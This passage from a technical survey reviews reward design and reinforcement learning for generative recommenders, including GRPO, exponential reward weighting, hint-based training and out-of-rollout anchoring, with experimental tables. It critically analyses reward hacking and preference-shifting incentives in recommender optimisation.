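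The ReRe paper looked for the problem in S-DPO, another variant with several negatives. On the industrial products log, the gap in implicit reward tracked accuracy poorly. It tracked accuracy better on the toys log, but accuracy changed too little there for a firm conclusion.

### A ranker that helps in some cases

A service that already has a ranking model can use it as a reward model, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did at the Chinese online retailer JD.com in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. The reward for each generated product was the ranking model's click score. That model was trained on products that JD.com displayed, so its scores may be inaccurate for products the site rarely showed.

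They first checked whether the ranker orders candidates better than the generator does. With 50 candidates per user, the recorded next item was at position 15.8 on average in the generator's order and 15.3 in the ranker's. In the 42% of these cases where the generator placed the item outside its top third, the ranker moved it up from an average position of 30.1 to 18.7. With 128 candidates, the ranker's order was slightly worse than the generator's.

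This comparison overstates the ranker's skill because it uses only cases where the generator did badly, and almost any other order would look like an improvement on those. A random shuffle of 50 candidates would put the item at position 25.5 on average, so only about seven of the eleven positions are evidence of skill. Xu and colleagues then narrowed the selection to cases where the ranker placed the item in its own top third and all irrelevant items near the bottom. The improvement doubled to 23 positions, but any item outside the generator's top third and inside the ranker's must have moved up.

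Their training method, AdaGRPO, uses a filter based on the same idea. The loss for training example $i$ is

$$L_i = L_{\text{SFT},i} + c\, a_i L_{\text{GRPO},i}$$

where $c$ is a fixed weight and $a_i$ is either 0 or 1. With 50 sampled candidates, $a_i$ is 1 only if three conditions hold:

1. The generator ranks the recorded item below position 16, so supervised training alone has not yet taught it this choice.
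2. The ranker places the recorded item among its top 16.
3. The ranker places five products generated for other users all below position 45.

The last condition tests whether the ranker can recognise products unrelated to this user. If any condition fails, the model learns only from the recorded item. The table gives the results at the end of training.

| Training | hit@10 | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|
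| Supervised only | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Both, fixed weight | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, condition 1 only | 11.48% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, all conditions | 11.63% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the ranker's average click score for the top ten from 0.198 to 0.216 while hit@10 fell, which is reward hacking. Most of AdaGRPO's advantage over the fixed weight came from the first condition, which does not involve the ranker.

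The paper's main result is a rise in hit@10 from 11.01% to 12.18%, at the best point during training. The final 11.63% is a safer basis for comparison, since the highest point on a fluctuating curve is partly luck. Even that gain is uncertain. Xu and colleagues divided the test set into five equal groups by difficulty, and the group results average 10.66% for the fixed weight and 10.71% for AdaGRPO. These averages should equal the overall figures of 11.06% and 11.63%, but they are lower, and the gap between them is 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.57.

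In a live test lasting about a week, AdaGRPO raised product page views by 0.43% and the click rate by 0.27%, both statistically significant. The fixed-weight version showed no significant gain in either measure, but it was tested earlier in the month against a different control group. The filter has not removed the underlying problem. Xu and colleagues trained on only one week of data, partly because hit@10 dropped sharply when they trained ordinary GRPO on more, and they have not yet established whether AdaGRPO can use a longer period.

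### Learning only from observed rewards

*Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy et al., 2026) avoids predicted rewards. Its method is supervised training on the log, like Netflix's GenRec, with each recorded choice weighted by $\exp(r/\lambda)$. Here $r$ is the reward the user actually gave, such as a star rating, and the temperature $\lambda$ controls how much rewards matter.

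The formula follows from the trade-off behind the KL penalty. For each history $s$, the ideal policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability of item $a$ in the log. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative $r - \lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{log}}) - \lambda$ has to be the same for every item at the maximum. Solving for $\pi$ gives

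$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Recorded choices already occur with the frequencies $\pi_{\text{log}}$, so weighting each one by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ is enough to make the model learn $\pi^*$, and there is no need to estimate the old system's display probabilities.

Suppose 60% of users with a given history watched film A and rated it 3, and 40% watched film B and rated it 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 20 and 148, and the model gives B a probability of 83%. With $\lambda = 2$, B gets 64%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, it gets 97%. Using the ratings themselves as weights would give B only 53%.

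A low temperature also magnifies accidents, such as a careless five-star rating. Chidambaram and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. They assume that observed rewards equal the true ones plus independent noise that averages zero. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected reward falls short of the log's by no more than

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log(2|A|/\delta)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise and $|A|$ is the number of items. They describe the bound as informative even for large catalogues because it grows so slowly with $|A|$. For the 3,706 films in their version of MovieLens-1M, however, noise of half a star and $\delta = 0.05$ give a limit of 4.9 stars. On a scale from 1 to 5, no policy can lose more than 4. A second bound does depend on $\lambda$, but they call its practical recommendation conservative and advise choosing $\lambda$ by testing.

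Noise also has an effect that averaging does not remove. At $\lambda = 1$, a film that everyone rates 4 has a weight of 55. If half of the viewers rate a film 3 and the other half rate it 5, its average weight is 84, although the mean rating is the same. Training therefore favours the divisive film unless the model can predict from a viewer's history whether they will like it.

The experiments compared exponential weights with linear weights, PPO, and a version of DPO that used a reward model to choose the better of two generated items. Each test counted only films or books the user later rated at least 4.5. The predicted rating is the reward model's average rating for generated items.

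| Method | MovieLens-1M NDCG@10 | Predicted rating | MovieLens-20M NDCG@10 | Predicted rating | Amazon Books NDCG@10 | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.130 | 3.87 | 0.175 | 3.74 | 0.033 | 4.28 |
| PPO | 0.030 | 4.48 | 0.116 | 3.75 | 0.009 | 4.45 |
| DPO | 0.009 | 3.37 | 0.020 | 4.40 | 0.001 | 4.86 |
| Linear weights | 0.144 | 3.66 | 0.185 | 3.79 | 0.035 | 4.34 |
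| Exponential weights | 0.147 | 3.69 | 0.191 | 3.86 | 0.036 | 4.34 |

The paper attributes the collapse of PPO and DPO to reward hacking, and says that both had the highest predicted ratings on every dataset. Its figures support this for both methods on Amazon Books. On MovieLens-1M, however, DPO had the lowest predicted rating as well as the lowest accuracy, so it failed even to raise the reward.

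The reward model was also weak. On MovieLens-1M its mean squared error was 1.22, barely better than predicting the same rating for every film (1.24) and worse than predicting each film's average (0.92). OneRec's reward model improved live results at Kuaishou, so this failure is not evidence against reward models in general. Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO or DPO to do better where a reward model generalises well.

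Exponential weights beat linear ones on all three public logs, but only by small margins. On MovieLens-1M, the difference in hit@10 was about 16 of 1,530 test cases. On Netflix data, NDCG@10 was a little over twice as high with exponential weights as with linear ones. Temperatures between about 0.5 and 1 worked best on the public logs.

The paper calls the method "immune to reward hacking", which is true only in that there is no reward model to exploit. The observed reward can still be a poor measure of what the operator wants. Suppose $r$ is a watch-time score, and a sensational clip scores 5 while a documentary scores 4, but viewers would say afterwards that the clip was worth 2 to them and the documentary 5. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights raise the clip's odds against the documentary by a factor of 2.7, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ by 7.4. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes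 noise that averages zero, and this error is always in the same direction. The public experiments used star ratings as both the reward and the test, so they could not have revealed such an error.

### Computed and perceived diversity

GPTRec's diversity reward has no prediction error either, but ILD doesn't measure whether anyone wants the items. Suppose a service shows every MovieLens user the same ten obscure films, which share no genres and which nobody wants. ILD is at its maximum of 0.50 and NDCG is 0, so their sum is 0.50. That is higher than the 0.44 scored by both BERT4Rec and GPTRec after imitation.

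After fine-tuning for this sum, GPTRec scores 0.56, which is better than the useless list. If diversity counts three times as much, however, the useless list scores 1.50 and the same GPTRec model scores 1.43. This happened in practice with BLADE, which lost nearly all relevance when the reward measured only calibration. GPTRec's popularity bias also rose on MovieLens, a milder side effect of a reward that omits something the operator may care about.

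Even among relevant films, genre labels may not capture the variety that people see. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022) tested this by asking more than 500 people to judge lists of films and recipes, then comparing the judgements with several versions of intra-list similarity, the counterpart of ILD. Only some versions tracked perceived diversity well, so the researchers recommend validating the chosen version for each application. Nobody has done this for GPTRec's lists. Their higher ILD therefore shows that their genre labels are more varied, but users may notice a larger or smaller difference than the ILD values indicate.

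People do seem to value some computed diversity. Ziegler and colleagues, who introduced intra-list similarity in 2005, asked more than 2,100 members of a book site to rate lists of recommendations. Diversifying the lists by subject lowered their accuracy but raised satisfaction, particularly for one of the two algorithms tested. An operator could use such a study to choose the weight on diversity. Without one, the weight in a formula like NDCG plus ILD depends only on the scales of the two measures.

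### Engagement as a stand-in for satisfaction

Most of the live systems discussed so far learn from clicks, watch time and similar behaviour. This assumes that people's choices reflect what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. *More Than What Was Chosen* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption fragile because real choices are often noisy and inconsistent. Noise alone would average out over enough data. The problem is more serious if some content reliably attracts attention that users later regret giving it.

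Milli and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2025 study of Twitter. They asked users about posts selected by the platform's engagement-based ranking and posts from a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. The study covers one platform and one kind of content. The gap between engagement and satisfaction may be smaller on a film service, where a choice takes more thought and a viewing lasts two hours.

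Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe YouTube's goal as long-term satisfaction, which can be observed only through sparse and noisy signals over days or weeks. The ranking model therefore trains on an engineered reward based on users' behaviour within a session. They warn that a model can get better at predicting a poorly defined reward while satisfaction declines.

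Their solution is to test the reward itself. Language-model agents propose new reward definitions, check them against logs, and send the most promising to live experiments, where the choice depends on other metrics. Comparing training losses doesn't show which of two rewards is better, because the model predicts a different target for each.

According to the paper, such an agent might hypothesise that shared videos yield more watch time. This could be true of the logged data and still make a bad reward. If people share videos they have already enjoyed at length, promoting shared videos may not make anyone watch longer, and it may favour videos that provoke people into sharing. Live experiments can catch this mistake if the metrics used to judge them measure satisfaction better than the reward does. But the paper also calls those metrics business metrics, and an experiment that measures only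 longer-term engagement would not detect content that keeps people coming back without pleasing them.

Asking users directly also has problems. Few people answer surveys, those who do may differ from the rest, and people may claim to want documentaries they never watch. Behaviour is often informative too, since someone who abandons every horror film after five minutes probably dislikes horror. A reward can include signs of regret, such as presses of the dislike button in OneRec-V2, although mildly dissatisfied users seldom press it.

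### Rewards that users' preferences can satisfy

So far we have treated the user's preferences as fixed, and the system's task as finding items that suit them. But recommendations can also influence what people like, so a system with a long-term reward can also raise it by making users easier to satisfy.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 40% of gossip videos, but the rate for gossip rises to 80% after they have seen five gossip videos. Cooking is the better choice for a single recommendation. Over ten recommendations, however, cooking gets an average of 5 clicks and gossip gets $5 \times 0.4 + 5 \times 0.8 = 6$. A policy that maximises total clicks will therefore recommend gossip, even if it has no representation of manipulation and nobody intended this result.

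Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in 2022 with simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. They trained a model of those changes on interaction histories and used it to predict how a new recommender would shift preferences. They then penalised shifts outside a range they defined as safe, such as the shifts that would occur without the recommender's influence. In the simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. This shows that the mechanism is possible and that a penalty can work when the model of users is good enough, but not how strongly real preferences respond.

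The incentive to change users' tastes depends on how far into the future the reward extends. ReRe's reward covers one item and GPTRec's covers one list, so changing a user's later tastes doesn't increase either reward in training. YouTube's systems are more exposed to this incentive because they add up rewards over time. A recommender trained only on immediate rewards can still change preferences as a side effect, since people may come to like what they see often. The next model then trains on those altered choices.

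Experiments on real people have so far found small effects, at least for political opinions. Liu and colleagues (2025) had nearly 9,000 participants use a video site resembling YouTube, with recommendations manipulated to be either balanced or slanted. The slant changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their views about policy. However, the exposure was short, and opinions about policy may be harder to change than a taste for gossip. Some changes in preference are also harmless. Someone who learns to enjoy jazz through a music service becomes easier to satisfy, but that change looks the same in any measure of engagement as one the listener would regret.

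## One recorded choice per user: missing and false learning signals

The simplest reward for fine-tuning a generative recommender is 1 for the recorded next item and 0 for anything else. Training on math problems uses the same kind of reward, with the correct answer in place of the recorded item. The recommendation reward needs no reward model, and in the ReRe experiments it rose and fell with accuracy.

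A recorded choice is much weaker evidence than the correct answer to a mathematical problem, as Chen and colleagues explain. Any other answer to the problem is wrong, but a customer who bought printer paper might just as well have bought ink that day. Shoppers also choose from the same catalogue, so an item that one customer passed over is often the next purchase of someone with almost the same history, whereas a wrong answer to one problem is rarely the right answer to a similar one. And a retrieval model may return more than a thousand candidates, while a person with a mathematical problem reads one answer.

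As a result, many training examples teach the model nothing, and others teach it to avoid items that people want.

### Rollouts without a hit

If no sample in a GRPO group matches the recorded item, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the example contributes nothing. If the model gives the recorded item a probability of 2% and draws 16 items independently, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$. At a probability of 0.3%, the chance is less than 5%.

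Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with rollouts of 16 different items on five logs of Amazon purchases. At the start of reinforcement learning, the rollout contained the recorded item for 42% of training examples on the Industrial log, 37% on Office, 24% on Beauty, 16% on Toys and 11% on Sports. Longer training does not always solve the problem. In *ReCast*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a run of OpenOneRec, a public training pipeline. After 20,000 steps, about 85% of groups still had no hit, and another 13% had exactly one.

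In one case, reinforcement learning did not improve the recommender. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, built a recommender for Forum, a Facebook app for people who use Groups heavily. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to generate the semantic ID of the next post a user would like, share, save or comment on. After supervised training, hit@10 was 0.0667 on 86,648 test users. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, it was 0.0651, a loss of about 140 hits. A second run, which added a reward for ranking the right post higher, also ended at 0.0651.

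In both runs, about 95% of the groups had identical rewards throughout. The ranking reward could not help because it only makes a difference in groups that contain a hit. The average reward was flat from the first hundred steps to the last hundred, and the model hardly changed.

Li and colleagues offer a second explanation. A semantic ID has only three codes, and supervised training already teaches each one directly, so a reward has no long chain of reasoning to reorganise. This cannot be the main obstacle, because Chen and colleagues improved NDCG@10 on four of their five logs with IDs of the same length. The exception, Sports, had the fewest hits, which fits the first explanation better.

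One remedy is to sample more items per user. If each sample has a 0.3% chance of being a hit, going from 16 to 64 samples raises the chance of at least one hit from 5% to 17%, but it also quadruples the computation needed for sampling. Li and colleagues consider partial credit more promising. An item that shares its first two codes with the recorded one would earn more than an unrelated item, so rewards would differ within almost every group. They did not test this, and it carries a risk, because ReRe's semantic reward also gave credit for resemblance, and accuracy fell while that reward rose. Li and colleagues also advise developers to monitor the share of groups with non-zero advantages. In their runs, this share was already at its final level at the first step, long before the accuracy figures showed that training was not working.

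### Giving the model part of the answer

*Learning from Unreachable Rewards* observes that a wrong first code makes the recorded item unreachable, whatever codes follow. To address this, it reveals the beginning of the answer during training.

Suppose the recorded item has the codes 17, 203, 88 and 5. Before reinforcement learning begins, the supervised model tries 16 times to generate this item. If all 16 attempts fail, it gets the first code, 17, as a hint and tries 16 times to generate the other three. If these attempts fail too, the hint becomes 17 and 203, and so on, up to three codes. The method keeps the shortest hint that leads to a correct attempt.

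During reinforcement learning, the model samples only the codes after the hint, and GRPO compares the completed items. The hinted codes receive no advantage because the model did not sample them. A supervised loss with a small weight trains the model to predict them from the user's history, since no hints are available when the system serves real users.

Hints cut the share of groups that had no learning signal at the end of training from 55% to 12% on a log of arts and crafts purchases, and from 63% to 17% on a log of musical instrument purchases. The table shows the effect on accuracy, in percent. All three models start from the same supervised model, and the plain GRPO model is trained with only the exact-match reward.

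| Log | hit@10, supervised | GRPO | GRPO with hints | hit@50, supervised | GRPO | GRPO with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 10.94 | 11.79 | 11.80 | 18.44 | 16.81 | 19.85 |
| Arts | 11.64 | 12.15 | 12.57 | 19.41 | 19.06 | 20.06 |
| Games | 8.04 | 8.25 | 8.57 | 19.98 | 18.15 | 20.12 |

The hints improved hit@50 more than hit@10. On Instruments, hit@10 was practically the same with and without them, and NDCG@10 was slightly lower with them.

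Zhang and colleagues' method, ReCast, repairs empty groups more directly by replacing the least similar sample with the recorded item. It then raises the probability of the recorded item, lowers that of the wrong item that shares the most leading codes with it, and ignores the rest of the group. Compared with OpenOneRec's usual training, ReCast raised the hit rate of the first recommendation by 9% to 37% on five tasks, though the largest gain was from a very low base, 0.41% to 0.56%. ReCast matched the usual method's accuracy with only 4.1% as many samples.

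Other methods add a signal without inserting a complete answer. *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* gives the model information about the recorded item's codes when the rollout misses that item. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) works with recommenders that write down a user's likely interests before generating an item. It rewards each interest that returns the recorded item among the top results when used as a search query.

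Plain GRPO lowered hit@50 on all three logs in the table above, although it raised hit@10. An empty group provides no signal and does not push any item up or down, so the drop in hit@50 must come from the groups that contain a hit.

### Better at the top and worse further down

Chen and colleagues studied this damage in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on recorded purchases and then ran GRPO with three random seeds on each log. They used MiniOneRec's reward, including its penalty for highly ranked wrong items. To see what happened beyond the first ten results, they used the model to score every item in the catalogue and recorded the exact rank of each test user's next purchase.

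On Office, GRPO raised NDCG@10 from 11.59% to 12.55%, the kind of improvement most papers report. But hit@50 fell by 1.5 points to 24.22%, and hit@500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. The gain turned into a loss at about position 20. On Industrial, this happened at about position 50, and hit@500 fell by 1.5 points.

Items that the supervised model had scored as plausible but not outstanding dropped in rank. Among Office purchases that it had ranked between 11 and 50, the median rank fell from 26 to 44, and among those it had ranked between 201 and 500, the median fell from 326 to 497. Purchases that it had ranked between 2 and 10 rose slightly, from a median of 4 to 3.

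GRPO also concentrated the model's probability on fewer items, but this alone cannot lower hit@K, because the first $K$ items stay the same unless the ranking changes. GRPO must also have reversed some pairs of items that the supervised model had ordered correctly.

### What the exact objective would do

One might suspect that the objective itself sacrifices the lower ranks for the top ones. Chen and colleagues prove that it does not. Let $p(i \mid x)$ be the true probability that a user with history $x$ chooses item $i$ next. Recommending $i$ earns a reward of 1 with this probability, so the exact objective is to maximise the average of $p(i \mid x)$ over the policy's recommendations, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the supervised model $\pi_0$. As with exponential weights, the solution is

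$$\pi^*(i \mid x) \propto \pi_0(i \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(i \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

For any two items $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(a \mid x) - p(b \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose $a$ enters the first $K$ results and $b$ drops out. Then $\pi_0$ ranked $b$ above $a$, and $\pi^*$ ranks $a$ above $b$. This reversal requires an exponential factor greater than 1, so $a$ has a higher true probability than $b$. The same is true of every pair of entering and leaving items. Since equal numbers enter and leave, the sum of the true probabilities of the first $K$ results, which is the expected hit@K, cannot fall for any $K$.

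The experiments used $\beta = 0.001$, so an advantage of one percentage point in true probability multiplies an item's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The ideal policy would rank items almost entirely by true probability, so its ranking would be close to the best possible at every depth.

The proof covers the plain exact-match reward, not MiniOneRec's extra penalty. But that penalty cannot be the only cause of the loss, because plain GRPO also lowered hit@50 in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*.

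### How a penalty reaches the wrong users

Actual training differs from the exact objective because it uses one recorded choice per user instead of the true probabilities, adjusts only the sampled items, and uses a single network for all users.

With 16 samples, one hit and the plain reward, the recorded item has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the other 15 has −0.26. An item's advantages therefore sum to zero if it is the recorded one in one of every 16 such rollouts in which it appears. To adapt an example from Chen and colleagues, suppose black printer ink appears in 320 rollouts with a hit and is the recorded purchase in 10 of them. Its advantages add up to $10 \times 3.87 - 310 \times 0.26 \approx -42$, so training lowers its score overall.

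For those 320 customers, this may be reasonable, because only 3% of them bought ink next. But the network's shared parameters also lower ink's score for other customers with similar histories. If one of them is about to buy ink and the model ranks it 30th, the rollout of 16 items probably won't include it, so there is no reward and nothing in that customer's example raises ink's score again. An item that hardly ever appears in a rollout, such as a label printer, is hardly ever penalized and ends up ranked above ink.

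This explanation depends on the model sharing parameters between users. If the model stored a separate table of scores for each history, a rollout without a hit would change nothing, and a rollout with a hit would not reorder the unsampled items. But such a model could not recommend anything to a user with a new history.

Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by removing one half of the update at a time. With only the positive advantages, hit@500 on Office rose by 1.2 points instead of falling, but NDCG@10 no longer differed significantly from that of the supervised model. With only the negative advantages, hit@500 fell by 19 to 21 points on Office and Industrial. The negative advantages therefore cause the loss in hit@500, but the gain in NDCG@10 also depends on them, because the recorded item rises partly when its competitors fall.

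The choice of which items to penalise also matters. DPO, which compares the recorded item with one negative at a time, lowered hit@500 on Office by 4.1 points when the negatives came from the supervised model's own top candidates. With negatives drawn at random from the catalogue, hit@500 hardly changed. This is a reason for caution about ReCast, which penalises the wrong item closest to the recorded one. ReCast still did better than its baseline at 32 recommendations per user, the most that Zhang and colleagues measured, but its effect on longer lists is unknown.

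In a third test, Chen and colleagues predicted which users would get worse recommendations after reinforcement learning. Before running it, they took the supervised model's top 16 items for each training example and added up the advantages each item would receive across all examples. They then grouped test users by the total for the item they bought next. After reinforcement learning, hit@500 fell by 27 points among Office users whose next purchase had the most negative totals. It rose by about 3 points among those whose next purchase had a positive total, and by nearly 10 points among the few whose next purchase never appeared in any top 16.

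This pattern alone does not prove that the penalties are excessive. If the supervised model recommends ink to too many people, a correct adjustment would also hurt people who want ink and help others. The evidence of harm is that the losses outweigh the gains across all users.

### Preserving the order of unsampled items

GRPO's KL penalty cannot prevent the loss, because training estimates it from the sampled items, and the damage occurs among the others. Chen and colleagues add a second penalty for those. For each training example, they draw 16 items that are not in the rollout. Half share their first two codes with a sampled item and the other half share the first code, so most are plausible alternatives. They rescale the probabilities of these 16 items to add up to one, both for the supervised model ($q_0$) and for the model in training ($q_\theta$), and add

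$$0.1 \times \sum_i q_0(i) \log \frac{q_0(i)}{q_\theta(i)}$$

to the GRPO loss. They call this out-of-rollout anchoring.

For example, three such items might have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1% under the supervised model. If GRPO cuts all three to a tenth, their shares of the total remain 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the sum is zero, so the model can move probability from these items to its top recommendations. If GRPO cuts only the first item, to 0.3%, the shares become 0.09, 0.61 and 0.30, and the sum is 0.55. The added term therefore resists changes in the items' relative scores, like the change that put ink behind the label printer. It also applies to every example, including those whose rollout has no hit.

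The table gives the average of three runs, in percent.

| Log | NDCG@10, supervised | GRPO | GRPO with anchor | hit@500, supervised | GRPO | GRPO with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 11.59 | 12.55 | 12.64 | 52.84 | 47.69 | 52.14 |
| Industrial | 9.05 | 9.48 | 9.42 | 53.23 | 51.72 | 53.63 |
| Beauty | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.95 | 37.16 | 36.67 | 37.39 |
| Toys | 2.72 | 3.12 | 3.03 | 35.18 | 35.14 | 35.60 |
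| Sports | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 29.88 | 29.21 | 30.11 |

On Office, the anchor recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points that GRPO had lost. NDCG@10 with the anchor did not differ significantly from GRPO's in any run on any log. For the Office users whose purchases had the most negative totals, the loss in hit@500 shrank from 23 points to 3. The anchor helped even more with REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that had cut hit@500 on Office to 37.9%. With the anchor, hit@500 was 51.2%.

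Office is by far the clearest case. On Beauty, Toys and Sports, GRPO lowered hit@K by at most 0.8 percentage points for K of 100 or more, or 40 of 5,000 test users. Chen and colleagues did not tune reinforcement learning for these three logs.

All five logs are public Amazon data with at most 18,357 items each, and all results come from one language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Five hundred candidates are 14% of the Office catalogue but would be a tiny fraction of a large shop's. There was no live test, so it is unknown how many of the recovered items a ranking model would show to users.

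Chen and colleagues collected industry reports that show similar results. Taobao's retrieval model gained so little from GRPO that the company has not deployed that version. At Tmall, another Chinese shopping site, GRPO slightly raised the click hit rate for the first result but lowered it for the first ten.

The hit rate can fall even when the candidates are no worse. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes a search model for which GRPO raised a score based on judged relevance from 0.281 to 0.297, while recall@10 of recorded purchases fell from 0.284 to 0.278. Buyers can only purchase what they see, so a relevant product that the old system never displayed counts as a miss. Some of the purchased products that dropped out of the Office lists may likewise have been replaced by products that suited the customer equally well, but counting them would require relevance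 judgements. The anchor has the same problem, since it preserves the supervised model's order even where that order reflects what the old system displayed.

Chen and colleagues suggest changing the reward as well, for example by giving credit for items that users with similar histories chose. This would reduce false penalties at their source, but they have not tested it.

### Penalties that destabilise training

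Penalties can also make training unstable, whether or not an item deserves them. Let $p$ be the current probability of a sampled code and $q$ its probability when the model sampled it. PPO and GRPO multiply the advantage $A$ by the ratio $p/q$. The resulting push on the code's raw score, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, has the size

$$|A|\, \frac{p}{q}\,(1-p)$$

as long as clipping does not apply. Clipping does not cap this ratio for penalised codes. Suppose a penalised code had a probability of 0.0001 when the model sampled it, and updates on other examples have since raised it to 0.01. The ratio is 100, and this one code gets a push about a hundred times as strong as a newly sampled one.

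Capping the ratio, as the first version of OneRec did, prevents this, but another problem remains when the ratio is exactly 1. The push is then $|A|(1-p)$, which is strongest when the code is already so improbable that almost nothing is left to suppress. In OneRec-V2, the ratio is 1 for all videos that Kuaishou's older system selected, because training uses the current model's probability in place of the unknown original one.

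The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls this a gradient explosion and attributes it to the factor $1/p$ in the derivative of $\log p$. That explanation is incomplete because the factor multiplies the slope of $p$, which a softmax makes proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the push on the raw score never exceeds $|A|$. The problem in this case is that the push does not fade, so repeated penalties keep lowering the score and altering parameters that other items share. The team did observe unstable gradients from such samples.

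Its remedy, gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), replaces the denominator $q$ with

$$d = \begin{cases} \max(q,\, p) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ \max(q,\, 1-p) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

and treats $d$ as a constant when computing the gradient. For a penalised code, $d$ is at least $1-p$, so the push is at most $|A|\,p$ and fades as the code becomes less probable. A binary classifier behaves in the same way: if it already gives a negative example a probability near zero, it has almost nothing left to correct. The table compares the size of the push for an advantage of 1 or −1 and a clipping limit of $\epsilon = 0.2$.

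| Code | $p$ | $q$ | PPO or GRPO | GBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised, just sampled | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Penalised, more probable since sampling | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Rewarded, just sampled | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rewarded, more probable since sampling | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the last row, clipping stops PPO and GRPO from learning anything more from the sample, whereas GBPO still makes a small correction.

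Zheng and colleagues compared GBPO with GRPO and four other algorithms on a log of Steam games. They counted a run as collapsed if hit@10 on the validation data fell more than two percentage points below its previous best. The other five algorithms collapsed in all three of their runs, while GBPO did not collapse in any. On a log of sports products, the collapses coincided with sudden rises in the size of the gradients from penalised samples relative to those from rewarded ones. This supports the explanation but does not prove whether the rises or the collapses came first.

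GBPO's advantage is mainly in stability. On Steam, the best version of each reinforcement learning model from before any collapse had a hit@10 between 8.7% and 9.1%, with GBPO at 9.0%, compared with 7.6% for the supervised model. A developer who stops training in time therefore loses little by using another algorithm, but stopping in time is harder on a service that trains its model continuously. Reinforcement learning may not be necessary in this setting. In a single run on each of three Amazon logs, a model trained to copy the reward model's ranking beat GBPO on six of twelve accuracy measures and lost on the other six.

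Those experiments also avoided empty groups, because the reward came from a separate ranking model that marked the best five of 32 candidates as successes. The ranking model's mistakes therefore become part of the reward. GBPO cannot distinguish a bad recommendation from an item that the user merely did not happen to choose. Its limit on penalties rises with an item's probability, so the most plausible alternatives can receive the strongest penalties. Penalties on this kind of item caused the loss of recall on Office. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy only up to the tenth result, so GBPO's effect on longer candidate lists is unknown.

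## The same method in image models

Imitation followed by training on a reward is also common for models that analyse or generate images. These models learn from annotated or captioned pictures instead of interaction logs, so comparing them with recommender systems helps show which difficulties come from logs and which come with any reward.

### Rewards for finding objects

*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same problem as Petrov and Macdonald, a "misalignment" between a model's predictions and their intended use. One of the paper's models detects objects by drawing a box around each object in a photograph and naming it. The model outputs a sequence of tokens for the coordinates, class and confidence of each box. It first learns to reproduce human annotations token by token, which does not directly reward it for finding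 every object.

The second stage uses REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube adapted for its candidate selection. For each photograph $x$, the model samples two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and training follows the direction

$$\big[R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big]\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward. The second answer serves only as the expectation, so the method needs no value model. When the goal is recall, the reward is the number of annotated objects found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Suppose a photograph shows six objects. If $y$ finds five of them but marks one twice, it earns 4.7. If $y'$ finds four, it earns 4, and training makes $y$ more probable in proportion to the difference of 0.7.

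The table gives scores before and after this stage on COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs.

| Task | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, tuned for recall | Average recall, up to 100 boxes (%) | 54.4 | 68.4 |
| Detection, tuned for precision | Mean average precision (%) | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Panoptic segmentation | Panoptic quality (%) | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Captioning, larger model | CIDEr | 121.7 | 138.7 |

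Mean average precision also depends on whether the model is more confident in its correct boxes than in its wrong ones. Panoptic segmentation divides the whole image into labelled regions. CIDEr compares a caption with several written by people. Neither mean average precision nor panoptic quality is a sum of scores for single images, so Pinto and colleagues used approximations as rewards. For panoptic quality, they added up the overlap between matching regions and subtracted 0.3 for each predicted region that matched nothing. The metrics rose along with these rewards.

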